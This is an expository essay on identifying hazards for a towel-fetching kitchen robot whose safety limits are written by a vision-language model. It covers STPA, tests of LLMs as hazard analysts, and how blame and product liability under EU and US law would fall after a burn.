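System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of an accident model by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from what each part of a system controls. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) explains that STPA assumes most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that each work "as designed".

The analyst names the losses to prevent, such as a burned person, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as cloth touching a hot surface. She draws a diagram of what controls what, looks for ways each control action could be unsafe, and then works out what could cause each unsafe action. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can go wrong. In the kitchen, it applies to the arm's motion and also to the vision-language model, whose control action is to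 write limits:

| Problem | The arm moves the towel | The model writes limits |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | The arm doesn't lift the towel before reaching the pan | The pan gets no limit |
| Incorrect | The path crosses the pan | The limit covers the gripper but not the hanging cloth |
| Mistimed | The towel passes before the pan has cooled | The limit arrives after the arm has started |
| Wrong order | The arm fetches the towel before someone moves the pan | The model writes its limits before someone puts the pan down |
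| Prolonged | The arm waits with the towel above the pan | The limit stays long after the pan is cold |
| Stopped early | The knife limit halts the arm with the towel on the pan | The software drops the limit when the pan's label flickers |

The analyst finds the pan as soon as she asks when moving a towel would be unsafe. She also finds a case that a list of harms would probably miss, in which following the knife rule leaves the towel on the hot surface. But she needs to have named burns or fire as losses at the start, so the two methods work well together.

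The right-hand column helps find causes. For example, the pan's limit may be missing because the prompt asks for only the most critical obstacle, as in Hu and colleagues' system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA in this way to software that uses a language model for hazard analysis. The hazards it finds include a model call that nobody logs and an altered system description that steers the analysis.

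Both methods are harder to use when the engineer doesn't know what people will ask the robot to do. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that listing a robot's functions in advance fails when users give it open-ended instructions. It proposes deducing hazards from attributes instead of looking them up by the object's label. For example, "metal", "just off the stove" and "touching dry cloth" together imply a burn hazard, whether the object is a frying pan, a baking tray or something the engineer never listed.

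### Harm from obeying the rules

ISO 21448 requires carmakers to argue that neither performance insufficiencies nor specification insufficiencies create unreasonable risk. Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Management Core*, claim that the standard gives general guidelines for finding performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for specification insufficiencies. They propose one with two rounds:

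1. Assume that the vehicle does exactly what its specification requires, and look for harm that could still follow. Revise the specification until the remaining risk is acceptable.
2. Look for harmful departures from the specified behaviour, and check that the total risk is still acceptable.

In their example, a car's rules state that a pedestrian near a crosswalk intends to use it and that the car must stop for her. The researchers then have the pedestrian cross some distance in front of the crosswalk. She no longer counts as "near" it, so no rule requires the car to stop, and it would keep its speed even with perfect sensors. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar gap.

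Salem and colleagues also show how to decide whether such a gap matters. They imagine 1,000 automated vans running 22 hours a day, with three near misses per van each year, one in 3,000 of them fatal. That makes one death a year across the fleet, or about 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per operating hour. From Berlin accident data, they estimate 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ crosswalk deaths per hour of human driving. The imagined fleet's rate is about 270 times higher, so the specification would have to change. They offer these numbers only as an illustration, since they made up the near-miss rate.

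On the 100-cell counter, the first round would find the nine pan cells, because the knife rule allows them even when perception is perfect. The second round would find the two knife cells that the camera's error leaves unblocked.

However, the method has to be given the hazards, through a list of hazard sources and a catalogue of scenarios. Salem and colleagues treat gaps in either as out of scope. Their example begins with a log that already includes collisions with pedestrians at crossings. In the kitchen, someone would first have to list "hot surface" as a hazard source.

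### Injury records, near misses and cooks

Salem and colleagues suggest accident databases and expert analysis as sources for that list. For a kitchen robot, an engineer could group injury and product-recall records by type of harm and check that each type has a rule, which would make burns from pans hard to overlook.

*RECALL-MM* (2025) turns consumer product recalls into a dataset and tests whether a language model can predict a product's hazards from a description of its picture. The model chooses from ten categories. Each record names only one hazard although a product may have several, so the score doesn't penalise extra predictions. A model that chose all ten categories every time would therefore score very well, but a robot that tried to avoid every predicted hazard could do very little.

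Records also miss some hazards. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) relies on voluntary aviation reports, and warns that they over-represent hazards that occurred, that someone noticed and that people survived. Near-miss reports from kitchens would probably have the same bias. A cook might report a towel that caught fire but not one that brushed a hot pan without damage. People can also feel heat and smell smoke, so their accident records may contain few cases of the slow scorching that a robot without those senses could cause.

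Cooks and robot operators know about hazards that never get reported. Some cooks leave a cloth on a hot handle as a warning, and a robot sent to fetch a towel might take that one. An engineer could stand with several cooks at the actual counter, go through the robot's task step by step and ask what they would warn a new colleague about. She should do this before showing them the model's rules, since a list about knives may keep them thinking about knives. Asking can take very little effort, and Uber's operators could have pointed out the gap in its pedestrian rules.

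### Language models as hazard analysts

According to Fraunhofer IIS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, compiling a sufficiently complete list of hazards often takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. Language models are much faster. In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, Liang and Sin (2026) report that language models produced about 200 rows of a hazard worksheet in 20 minutes, but they note that few expert worksheets from industry are available for checking such output.

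Existing comparisons with experts give mixed results. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers go through a plant's diagram and ask what would happen if, say, a flow stopped or a pressure rose. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models the same diagram and compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. The validity percentages measure false alarms and don't show how many of the expert's scenarios the models missed.

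*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a much larger comparison, with 3,000 cases from the work of certified car-safety engineers. The team tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on 1,000 of them. All concern one malfunction, a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. Each model had to describe the accident that could follow, name the people at risk and rate the risk. The team ran each model with two kinds of prompt, one of which asked it to write out its reasoning first.

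The models scored above 0.9 out of 1 for naming the people at risk in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt, but none scored above 0.2 for the chain of events from malfunction to accident. Those low scores are hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the models as generally good at generating hazardous events. The models often left out details such as a bend, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In one published example, the expert described a car surging downhill into a vehicle 33 m ahead, while the model described a straight road and gave no distance. But the scenario as printed doesn't mention a hill, so the model may have had no way of including one.

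Underrating a hazard can have the same effect as omitting it. Car-safety engineers give each hazardous event a level from A to D, with D the most demanding, or "QM", meaning ordinary quality management is enough. Overall, the nine models gave a QM rating to 14.9% of the events that experts had placed in levels A to C. That share rose to 41.0% when the models wrote out their reasoning first, whereas written reasoning had improved the score in CORE's image test. The models also overrated some events, for instance by giving level D instead of B to a case where the driver had plenty of room to avoid a pedestrian. A few hand-written rules of thumb rated risk better than 5 of the 18 combinations.

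STPA has also proved difficult for models working alone. Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found that ChatGPT and Gemini did not reason about the system as a whole or build on their own earlier answers, which is a serious fault because each step in STPA depends on the one before. Martins, da Silva and colleagues, in *Improving System Safety in Aviation*, got better results from a small model they trained for the first step, extracting losses, hazards and safety constraints from a description of a system. Its precision was about 80% and its recall 81%, so it missed about a fifth of the correct items. But language models wrote 99 of the 134 descriptions and their reference answers, so the scores partly measure agreement with other models.

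People and models get the best results by working together. Iyenghar used ChatGPT to analyse four kinds of machine, including motorised gates and printing presses. After experts gave feedback, ChatGPT's answers agreed completely with the reference analyses. ChatGPT can therefore use expert feedback, but it might not have found every hazard without it. It also suggested additional scenarios, which is a good reason to use it.

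Siddique argues that the order of work matters because an engineer who starts from a model's list of hazards tends to check what is there instead of looking for what is missing. He estimates that 60% to 70% of her effort goes into checking, but he did not measure this. In one arrangement he prefers, people and the model work separately and a lead analyst merges their lists. In another, the engineer writes her own list first and then asks the model what she has missed.

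### Votes and overlapping lists

Asking one model several times is cheaper than asking several experts. Suppose each of five independent queries omits a given hazard with probability 0.2. A majority vote omits it when at least three queries do:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The majority vote cuts the omission rate from 20% to 5.8%. Keeping every hazard that any of the five answers mentions would cut it to 0.03%. But if each answer also had a 20% chance of including a particular false hazard, that hazard would appear on the combined list 67% of the time, compared with 5.8% under the majority vote.

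If the model always omits hot pans, the omission rate is 100% under either method. Querying one model five times can't reveal the omission, because the five answers agree.

Two independent reviewers can provide an estimate of how many hazards are still missing. Ecologists use the same calculation, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 hazards and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found half of the first one's hazards. If she finds half of all hazards, her 15 imply a total of 30:

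20 × 15 / 10 = 30

Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, so about five remain. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, and by a standard error calculation the total could be as high as about 36.

The calculation assumes that a hazard found by one reviewer is no more or less likely than any other to be found by the second. In practice, both will find the obvious hazards, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low. If neither reviewer thinks about heat, burn hazards don't affect any of the three numbers, and the estimate stays at 30 however many there are. Two language models would be a poor pair of reviewers because models tend to fail for the same reasons. A cook and an electrician would share fewer blind spots, but if they look for different things, they may find so few of the same hazards that the estimate is too high.

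The order of work matters here as well. Suppose the second reviewer reads the first list before starting, accepts 18 of its 20 hazards and adds five of her own. The two reviewers have again found 25 hazards, but her seeing the first list is enough to change the estimated total to 20 × 23 / 18, or 25.6, which suggests that almost nothing is missing.

### A hot pan in the knife's place

A good list of hazards doesn't guarantee that the robot's model will write rules for them. An engineer can test this with paired scenes. She photographs the counter with the knife on it, then with a hot pan in its place. The towel, the person, the lighting, the camera and the prompt stay the same. She repeats each query several times, because the model's answers vary, and compares the limits it writes for the two scenes. The test is safe and quick because the arm never has to move.

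| Exchange | What should happen to the rule |
|---|---|
| Knife for hot pan | It should now keep the hanging towel away from the heat |
| Knife for wooden spoon | The special limit should disappear |
| Hot pan for cold pan, colour camera only | Nothing, since the pictures look the same |
| Hot pan for cold pan, thermal camera added | The heat limit should disappear |
| Towel for steel ladle, next to the hot pan | The limit for hanging cloth should disappear |

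If the pan gets no limit, the engineer asks the model what the object is. The answer "frying pan" points to a specification error, while "plate" points to a perception error. If the pan gets the same 0.3 m gripper limit as the knife, the model may be giving every object a standard buffer without considering heat. The harmless wooden spoon helps to check this, because a model that puts a limit around every object would pass a test with only dangerous ones.

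With only a colour camera, the safe result is a cautious limit around both the hot pan and the cold pan. A limit around only one would be due to chance or to a difference between the two photographs that the engineer hadn't noticed.

Someone still has to think of heat before making the pair. A list of attributes like those in *ARGOS* can suggest other pairs, such as a full and an empty cup or a plugged-in and an unplugged kettle. But the pairs won't include any hazard that depends on an attribute missing from the list.

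### Caution by default

For hazards that nobody lists, a robot can follow a default rule, such as keeping away from anything unfamiliar, but this can block a lot of useful work. Suppose the 100-cell counter also holds four harmless objects that the robot doesn't recognise, and the filter blocks a separate three-by-three area of safe cells around each. The robot then loses access to 36 of the 85 safe cells, or 42%. A few such objects in a line could stop the arm from delivering the towel.

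Whether detouring around unfamiliar objects is worthwhile depends on how serious the harm would be. If one unfamiliar object in a hundred is dangerous and each detour takes five seconds, the robot spends about eight minutes on detours for every harmful contact it avoids. That delay is easy to justify if it prevents a serious burn, but hard to justify if it only keeps a towel from getting damp.

Caution around unfamiliar objects also wouldn't cover the hot frying pan, because the robot recognises it but doesn't know its temperature. The default therefore has to apply to unknown properties as well as unknown objects, so that the robot treats a pan as hot until a sensor or a person indicates otherwise. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* does something similar for the people a robot serves, by flagging unknown properties instead of assuming they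 are safe.

A cautious robot could sometimes avoid stopping or taking a long way round by folding the towel so that less of it hangs down, lifting it higher, or asking whether the pan is hot. If it asks on every trip, people will probably stop paying attention, so it could ask once, when the pan first appears, and keep its distance if nobody answers.

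## Who answers for each kind of failure

Even a careful search will miss some hazards, so a robot may eventually burn someone because it had no rule about a hot pan. Moral blame and legal liability for the burn can differ. Under European product law, for example, a company can owe compensation even if nobody there did anything wrong.

### Three gaps that start with an incomplete specification

Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019), in *Mind the Gaps*, describe what happens to specifications, blame and compensation when machines take over decisions that people used to make. They identify three gaps:

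- The **semantic gap** lies between what people want the machine to do and what its specification states.
- The **responsibility gap** lies between helping to cause a harm and having had enough control over it to deserve blame.
- The **liability gap** is the risk that the injured person bears the cost because nobody else has a legal duty to pay.

The missing pan rule is a semantic gap, since people want nobody to get burned and the written rule covers only the knife. It can lead to a responsibility gap because, on a view that goes back to Aristotle, people deserve blame for an action only if they had control over it and understood its likely consequences. A company that couldn't write down everything it wanted from a robot has less control over whether the robot does it and is less able to predict what the robot will do instead.

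The same incompleteness makes compensation harder to get. In an English negligence claim, the injured person must prove that a company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, which is difficult if the harm arose in a situation that no specification covered. Burton and colleagues expect English negligence law to allow some incompleteness because autonomous machines bring large social benefits.

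Another part of the liability gap comes from the limits of vicarious liability. Under this rule of English law, a café must pay if a kitchen assistant it employs carelessly burns a customer, even if the café itself did nothing wrong. The rule doesn't apply if a robot causes the same burn, because a robot isn't a legal person and can't commit a legal wrong. The customer would have to show that the café was careless in choosing, maintaining or supervising the robot. Burton and colleagues think a user who follows the manufacturer's guidance will rarely be at fault. A café that replaces the assistant with a robot is therefore less likely to be liable, and the customer is less likely to be compensated.

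### Blame for a rule that no human wrote

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, quote his claim that, for a growing class of machine actions, "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions to assume the responsibility for them". Applied to the pan, the argument runs as follows:

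1. People deserve blame for a harm only if they had some control over its cause and knew, or should have known, that it could happen.
2. The vision-language model wrote the robot's limits at the counter, and no person read them before the arm moved.
3. So nobody controlled the missing rule or knew that it was missing, and nobody deserves blame for it.

The usual reply is that people made the decisions that led to the missing rule. Someone chose to let a model write the limits, wrote its prompt, set the format of its answers and allowed the arm to move without a human check. A company that tells the model to report only the most critical obstacle has decided that a second hazard will get no limit, even if it doesn't know that hazard will be a pan.

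Porter and colleagues point out that people who didn't know their actions would cause harm can still deserve blame if they took too little care to find out. Published tests show models omitting hazards even when they have a correct description of the scene, so a robot maker in 2026 can't reasonably claim that nobody could have known about this failure.

A defender of Matthias can answer that knowing some rule will be missing is different from knowing which one. A haulage firm knows that some of its drivers will make mistakes, but this doesn't make it blameworthy for each mistake. Suppose a robot maker tested a thousand kitchen scenes and made the robot treat every pan as hot, but the model still caused a burn through a hazard no expert had thought of. Letting the model write the rules might have been reasonable, and even safer than using a hand-written list. The maker chose the risk, but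 it's hard to say what it did wrong.

So the reply narrows the responsibility gap but doesn't close it. The remaining gap doesn't include a hot pan in a kitchen, because that hazard is too ordinary.

Even for an ordinary hazard, it can be hard to decide who is to blame when several firms each did part of the work. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The model developer may assume that the robot maker will test for missing rules, while the robot maker expects the integrator to do it on site. Porter and colleagues distinguish accountability for past harm from responsibility for keeping people safe in future. If one firm agrees beforehand to check that the robot has a rule about heat and then doesn't, it is much easier to decide who is accountable for a burn.

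Burton and colleagues suggest that designers could gain more control over what they specify by using reflective equilibrium, a method from the philosopher John Rawls. In this method, people compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise either until the two fit. A team of engineers and cooks might first judge that a towel may pass over a cold pan but not a hot one. On learning that the camera can't tell hot pans from cold ones, they might decide to treat every pan as hot and accept the detours, and others could then hold them to that decision.

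Burton and colleagues acknowledge that the method works during design and doesn't cover what happens afterwards. That is a serious limit if a model writes new rules for every scene, although the team could still choose the default rules and the tests.

Blame can also fall on someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the nearest human operator tends to take the blame. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs an impact to protect the people inside. In the same way, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it by absorbing the blame.

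The Tempe crash partly fits this description, but watching the road was the operator's job, and the NTSB also criticised Uber. In the kitchen, the nearest person is whoever left the hot pan on the counter, and they may not have known that the robot couldn't sense heat.

### The European liability directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024/2853) replaces a 1985 directive. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A robot sold before then stays under the older rules. Each member state must write the directive into national law and sets its own rules for calculating compensation.

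Burton and colleagues thought that the British law based on the older rules probably didn't cover software unless a company supplied it on a physical medium. Under the new directive, software is a product whether it runs on the robot or in the cloud, and the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. An online service counts as a component of the robot if the robot needs it to perform one of its functions and the robot maker has built it in or approved it. A vision-language model on a remote server can therefore be a component.

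**Defect.** A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large may expect, so a particularly trusting or suspicious customer doesn't change it. Courts have to consider all the circumstances, including several that bear directly on a robot whose rules come from a model:

- how people can reasonably be expected to use the robot, including lapses of concentration
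- the effect of any ability to learn or acquire new features after sale
- the effect of other products that people will use with it
- for a product whose purpose is to prevent damage, any failure to do so

The directive's introductory recitals, which guide its interpretation, add that a manufacturer remains liable for harm if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour, and that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. But a better product doesn't by itself show that an older one was defective, so the later sale of a robot with a thermal camera wouldn't be enough to prove that an earlier robot without one was defective.

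In Jackson's terms, this definition measures the robot against both the requirement, that nobody gets burned, and the specification. Even if a robot maker can show from the filter's log that the arm obeyed every limit it had, the robot may still be defective because the limits left out the pan.

The manufacturer of a defective product is liable without any proof of carelessness. The maker of a component is also liable if a defect in it made the whole product defective. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. No contract can limit what these companies owe the injured person.

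When several companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from any of them, and they then divide the cost under national law. Suppose the damages are €40,000 and a court would assign 60% to the robot maker, 30% to the model developer and 10% to the integrator. The robot maker might pay the customer the full €40,000 and recover €16,000 from the other two. But if the model developer is a small company whose contract with the robot maker rules out recovering money from it, the robot maker gets back only the integrator's €4,000 and bears the remaining €36,000.

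The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a robot maker builds such software into its product, the maker is liable for the software's defects, not the volunteers who wrote it. This matters for systems like CORE, which uses an open-weight model. A company that releases a model for free may still be acting commercially, depending on circumstances such as whether it collects personal data in return.

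**Burden of proof.** The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If her claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes.

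If proof is still excessively difficult because of technical complexity, she only has to show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused the harm. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

A customer burned by a robot may not need to know whether it misread the scene or lacked a rule, because either failure can make the robot defective. The distinction matters more when the companies argue over who should pay.

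A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so a company can't excuse itself by saying it hadn't read the research. The relevant period continues for as long as the manufacturer controls the product, which includes being able to send it software updates. Member states may keep or introduce exceptions to this defence, within limits.

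Whether the company is liable for a missing pan rule depends largely on how a court describes the defect. If the defect is the robot's tendency to omit hot pans from its rules, an engineer could discover it with a few photographs. If it is one omission in one unusual scene, the company can argue that no test would have found it. The first description seems more natural, because a defect is a property of the product and the omission is only one of its effects. No court can have decided this under the directive yet.

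A company can normally also avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. Burton and colleagues saw this as a major obstacle under the older law, since a machine might learn its dangerous behaviour later. The European Union has now removed this defence for defects that come from software or an online service within the manufacturer's control.

### Design and warning claims in the United States

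American product liability is mostly state law. Many courts draw on the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product isn't reasonably safe without it. The burned customer could propose a robot that treats every pan as hot, and the maker could object that it would take too many detours to be useful. The EU directive doesn't require her to propose another design, although evidence of one would help her.

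A failure-to-warn claim concerns what the maker told people. If the manual left out that the robot couldn't sense heat, the customer could argue that a warning would have led the staff to move the pan. A good warning might defeat this claim, but not necessarily the design claim. Some states judge designs by what ordinary consumers expect, which is closer to the European test. American courts have not settled when software on its own counts as a product.

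### Duties before anyone gets hurt

Liability law applies after an injury, while machinery law tries to prevent injuries by controlling what companies may sell. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. The original text gave 14 January, but IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety consultancy, lists the corrected dates.

Under the regulation, an outside body must assess certain high-risk products before sale. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, these include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. It is debatable whether this covers a vision-language model that writes a robot's limits. The model has a safety function and its answers vary, but if its parameters stay fixed after delivery, a manufacturer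 can argue that its behaviour is not self-evolving.

The regulation may not cover a robot meant for the home. CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a compliance guide, lists household appliances for domestic use among the electrical products the regulation leaves to other laws. So the same robot arm could fall under the regulation in a café but not in a private kitchen, where general product-safety law would still apply.

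In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* moved machinery from Section A to Section B of Annex I of the EU's AI Act, so most of the act's duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machinery directly. The European Commission must instead add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

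EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational risks, notes in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* that the real effect depends on what the Commission writes. A robot sold in 2027 may therefore have to meet general machinery requirements before the AI-specific ones exist.

The amendment also redefined "safety component" to cover any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A model that lists hazards for a safety filter seems to meet both criteria. Under the recitals, the provider of the AI system determines its intended purpose. A robot maker that uses a general-purpose model to write safety limits plainly intends it for robot safety, even though the model's developer may never have done so.

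Technical standards add detail to the regulations. They aren't laws, but a product that follows a standard the EU has formally recognised for a regulation is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. In May 2026, before the amendment passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers to base risk assessments on current technical standards until recognised ones appear. It also advised them to take account of the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

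Under ISO 12100, the designer considers both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The designer then has to reduce each risk in a fixed order, first through the design itself, then through guards and other protective measures, and only then through information for users. For a hot pan, the designer might first choose a gripper that folds the towel so that nothing hangs down, then set a limit around every pan. A line in the manual asking staff to mention hot pans comes last and can't replace a practicable design change or protective measure.

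In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, Part 1 is for the robot's manufacturer and Part 2 is for the integrator. The integrator has to assess the whole application, including the gripper, the objects it carries and the place where the robot works. The manufacturer of a bare arm doesn't know, for example, that the arm will carry towels past a stove.

The Machinery Regulation allows for this division too. Certifico's *Essential Health and Safety Requirements*, which reproduces part of the Regulation, shows that partly completed machinery doesn't have to meet requirements that the integrator can meet only when building it into the final machine. So the integrator is the obvious firm to ask about heat.

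These standards were not designed for rules written by models. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a preprint from a company that proposes its own certification scheme, argue that ISO 10218 covers physical matters such as collision forces and emergency stops, but not whether a robot recognises when it should decline to act. Their criticism is fair but limited, because an integrator who follows ISO 12100 still has to consider burns. The harder problem is that the integrator's assessment ends at handover, while the model continues to write new limits.

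Eide and Holt propose authorising each robot for one kind of task at one site, under a named responsible person. An injury that needs treatment would automatically cancel the authorisation. Naming someone would help with the problem of many hands. But if that person can't see or change the limits the model writes, they could become the crumple zone Elish describes.

### One burn with three possible causes

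Suppose that in March 2027 a company sells a robot with a safety filter to a café in the EU. A separate developer runs the vision-language model online. An integrator mounts the arm and camera at the counter and adapts the prompt. The towel in the robot's gripper then catches on a hot pan and pulls the pan onto a customer's hand.

Several parts of the European Union's directive apply whatever caused the failure. If the robot was defective, its maker owes the customer compensation for her injury and her scorched sleeve. The maker doesn't owe the café for the towel, because the café uses it only for work. The café isn't liable under the directive merely because it owns the robot, but the customer can sue it for carelessness under national law. Any carelessness by the café doesn't reduce what the maker owes her.

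The integrator counts as a manufacturer if it sells the complete installation as its own product, or if it substantially modifies the robot outside the maker's control and then puts it into service. If it only installs the robot as the maker instructs, its work is probably a service, and the customer would have to bring a claim under national law. Other questions of liability are open to argument, and the answers depend on the cause of the failure.

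#### The camera missed the pan

The segmentation software merged the pan with the steel tray under it, so the vision-language model never learned that there was a pan.

- **Model developer:** The developer of the vision-language model has a good answer, since its model had no chance to write the rule. The customer might have a claim against the company that supplied the segmentation software. If the vision-language model examined the image itself and overlooked the pan, its developer is more exposed, but one overlooked pan doesn't prove that a model is defective.
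- **Robot maker:** People can reasonably expect a kitchen robot to notice a pan in plain view, and the maker can't avoid the claim by blaming a supplier. Morally, it chose to rely on one camera although it knew that such software makes mistakes.
- **Integrator:** Its responsibility depends on the installation. It would share the blame if it had mounted the camera where a shelf hid part of the counter, or had skipped the calibration.
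- **Owner:** The café did little wrong unless it ignored something within its control, such as a greasy lens that the robot had asked it to clean.

#### The model saw the pan but wrote no rule

The model listed the knife, the pan and the customer, and wrote a limit only for the knife.

The model developer is more exposed to liability than before, because its model produced the incomplete list. But a component maker escapes liability if it proves that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions given by that product's manufacturer. A prompt limited to one obstacle, or an answer format with no way to express a heat hazard, would support this defence. The developer's presentation of the model also matters, because the public can expect more from a model advertised for robot safety than from a general-purpose chatbot. The developer might also argue that a list of hazards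 is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. That argument looks weak when the software turns the list directly into limits on a motor.

The robot maker could argue that its camera couldn't sense the pan's temperature, so no rule about hot pans was possible. The customer can reply that a rule covering all pans was still possible. The defence based on the state of knowledge is also unlikely to succeed, because many published tests have found missing hazards. The moral reply to Matthias is strongest in this version, because the maker decided how the rules would be written and whether anyone would check them.

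The integrator should have found the heat hazard in its own assessment of the counter. If it found the hazard and told the robot maker, the maker's failure to act looks worse. If it never checked, a court could find the integrator careless even if it isn't liable under the directive. The café's staff knew that the pan was hot, but they deserve little blame if nobody told them that the robot depended on them to move it.

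#### The owner's instruction named only knives

This robot takes its rules from the user, as the navigation system in *From Words to Safety* does. The café owner told it to stay away from knives, and the model translated her sentence correctly.

Here the model developer has the least to answer for, because its model did what the robot maker used it for. The owner has more to answer for than in the other versions. She knew that pans in her kitchen get hot, and a national court might well find her careless. Her responsibility still depends on whether she understood that the robot would apply only the limits she gave it, since someone who asks a human assistant to be careful with the knives expects him to know not to drag a towel through a hot pan.

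That expectation is also the main difficulty for the robot maker. Forgetting to mention a hazard is foreseeable use, and a sentence in the manual won't make an unsafe design safe. The maker would be in a better position if the robot had a default limit around pans, or had asked whether anything on the counter was hot. The integrator's responsibility depends on whether it explained the robot's limits at handover and whether it switched off any default rules.

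If the robot did ask, and the owner wrongly answered that nothing was hot, a court might find no defect. The customer would then have a claim only against the café, and would bear the cost herself if the café couldn't pay. The liability gap that Burton and colleagues describe would return in a smaller form.

If the owner burns her own hand instead, the directive allows a court to reduce her compensation for her own fault. If her damages were €40,000 and the court attributed half of the harm to her incomplete instruction, she would receive €20,000 from the maker of a defective robot. The customer, who had no part in the instruction, would still receive the full €40,000.

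### Records that could prove the cause

The three versions could look identical to someone standing at the counter. Telling them apart requires records from each stage:

| Record | What it could establish |
|---|---|
| Colour and depth images from before the burn | Whether the pan was visible, and whether the camera saw someone take it off the stove |
| Object labels and positions | Whether the software missed, misnamed or misplaced the pan |
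| The prompt, the model's input and its exact answer | Whether the model wrote a pan rule, and whether the format allowed one |
| The filter's limits, and commands before and after filtering | Whether a rule got lost or ended up in the wrong place |
| The owner's instructions, and the robot's questions to her | What the owner told the robot, and what the robot asked |
| Risk assessments, test results and contracts | What each company knew and which checks it had agreed to make |
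| Software versions and updates | Who controlled the software, and when the defect arose |

Unless the robot had a thermal camera, a court would probably have to infer the pan's temperature from the cook's memory or the severity of the burn.

The companies can use the records to show what happened, but to show why, they would also need to rerun the system with the true scene or the true rule supplied. This test works only with the same version of the model, and a developer that runs its model online may have replaced that version by the time of the trial.

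A court cannot order a company to hand over evidence that the company does not have. The directive's recitals partly address this by presuming that a product is defective if it lacks the logging equipment the law requires. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires machines with self-evolving behaviour or varying levels of autonomy to be able to record data on safety-related decisions, and the data must be kept for one year.

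That retention period may be too short for a burned customer. She has three years to start a claim from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. If she first asks for the logs after 18 months, the robot maker may have lawfully deleted the model's answer, which is the best evidence of whether there was ever a rule for the pan.
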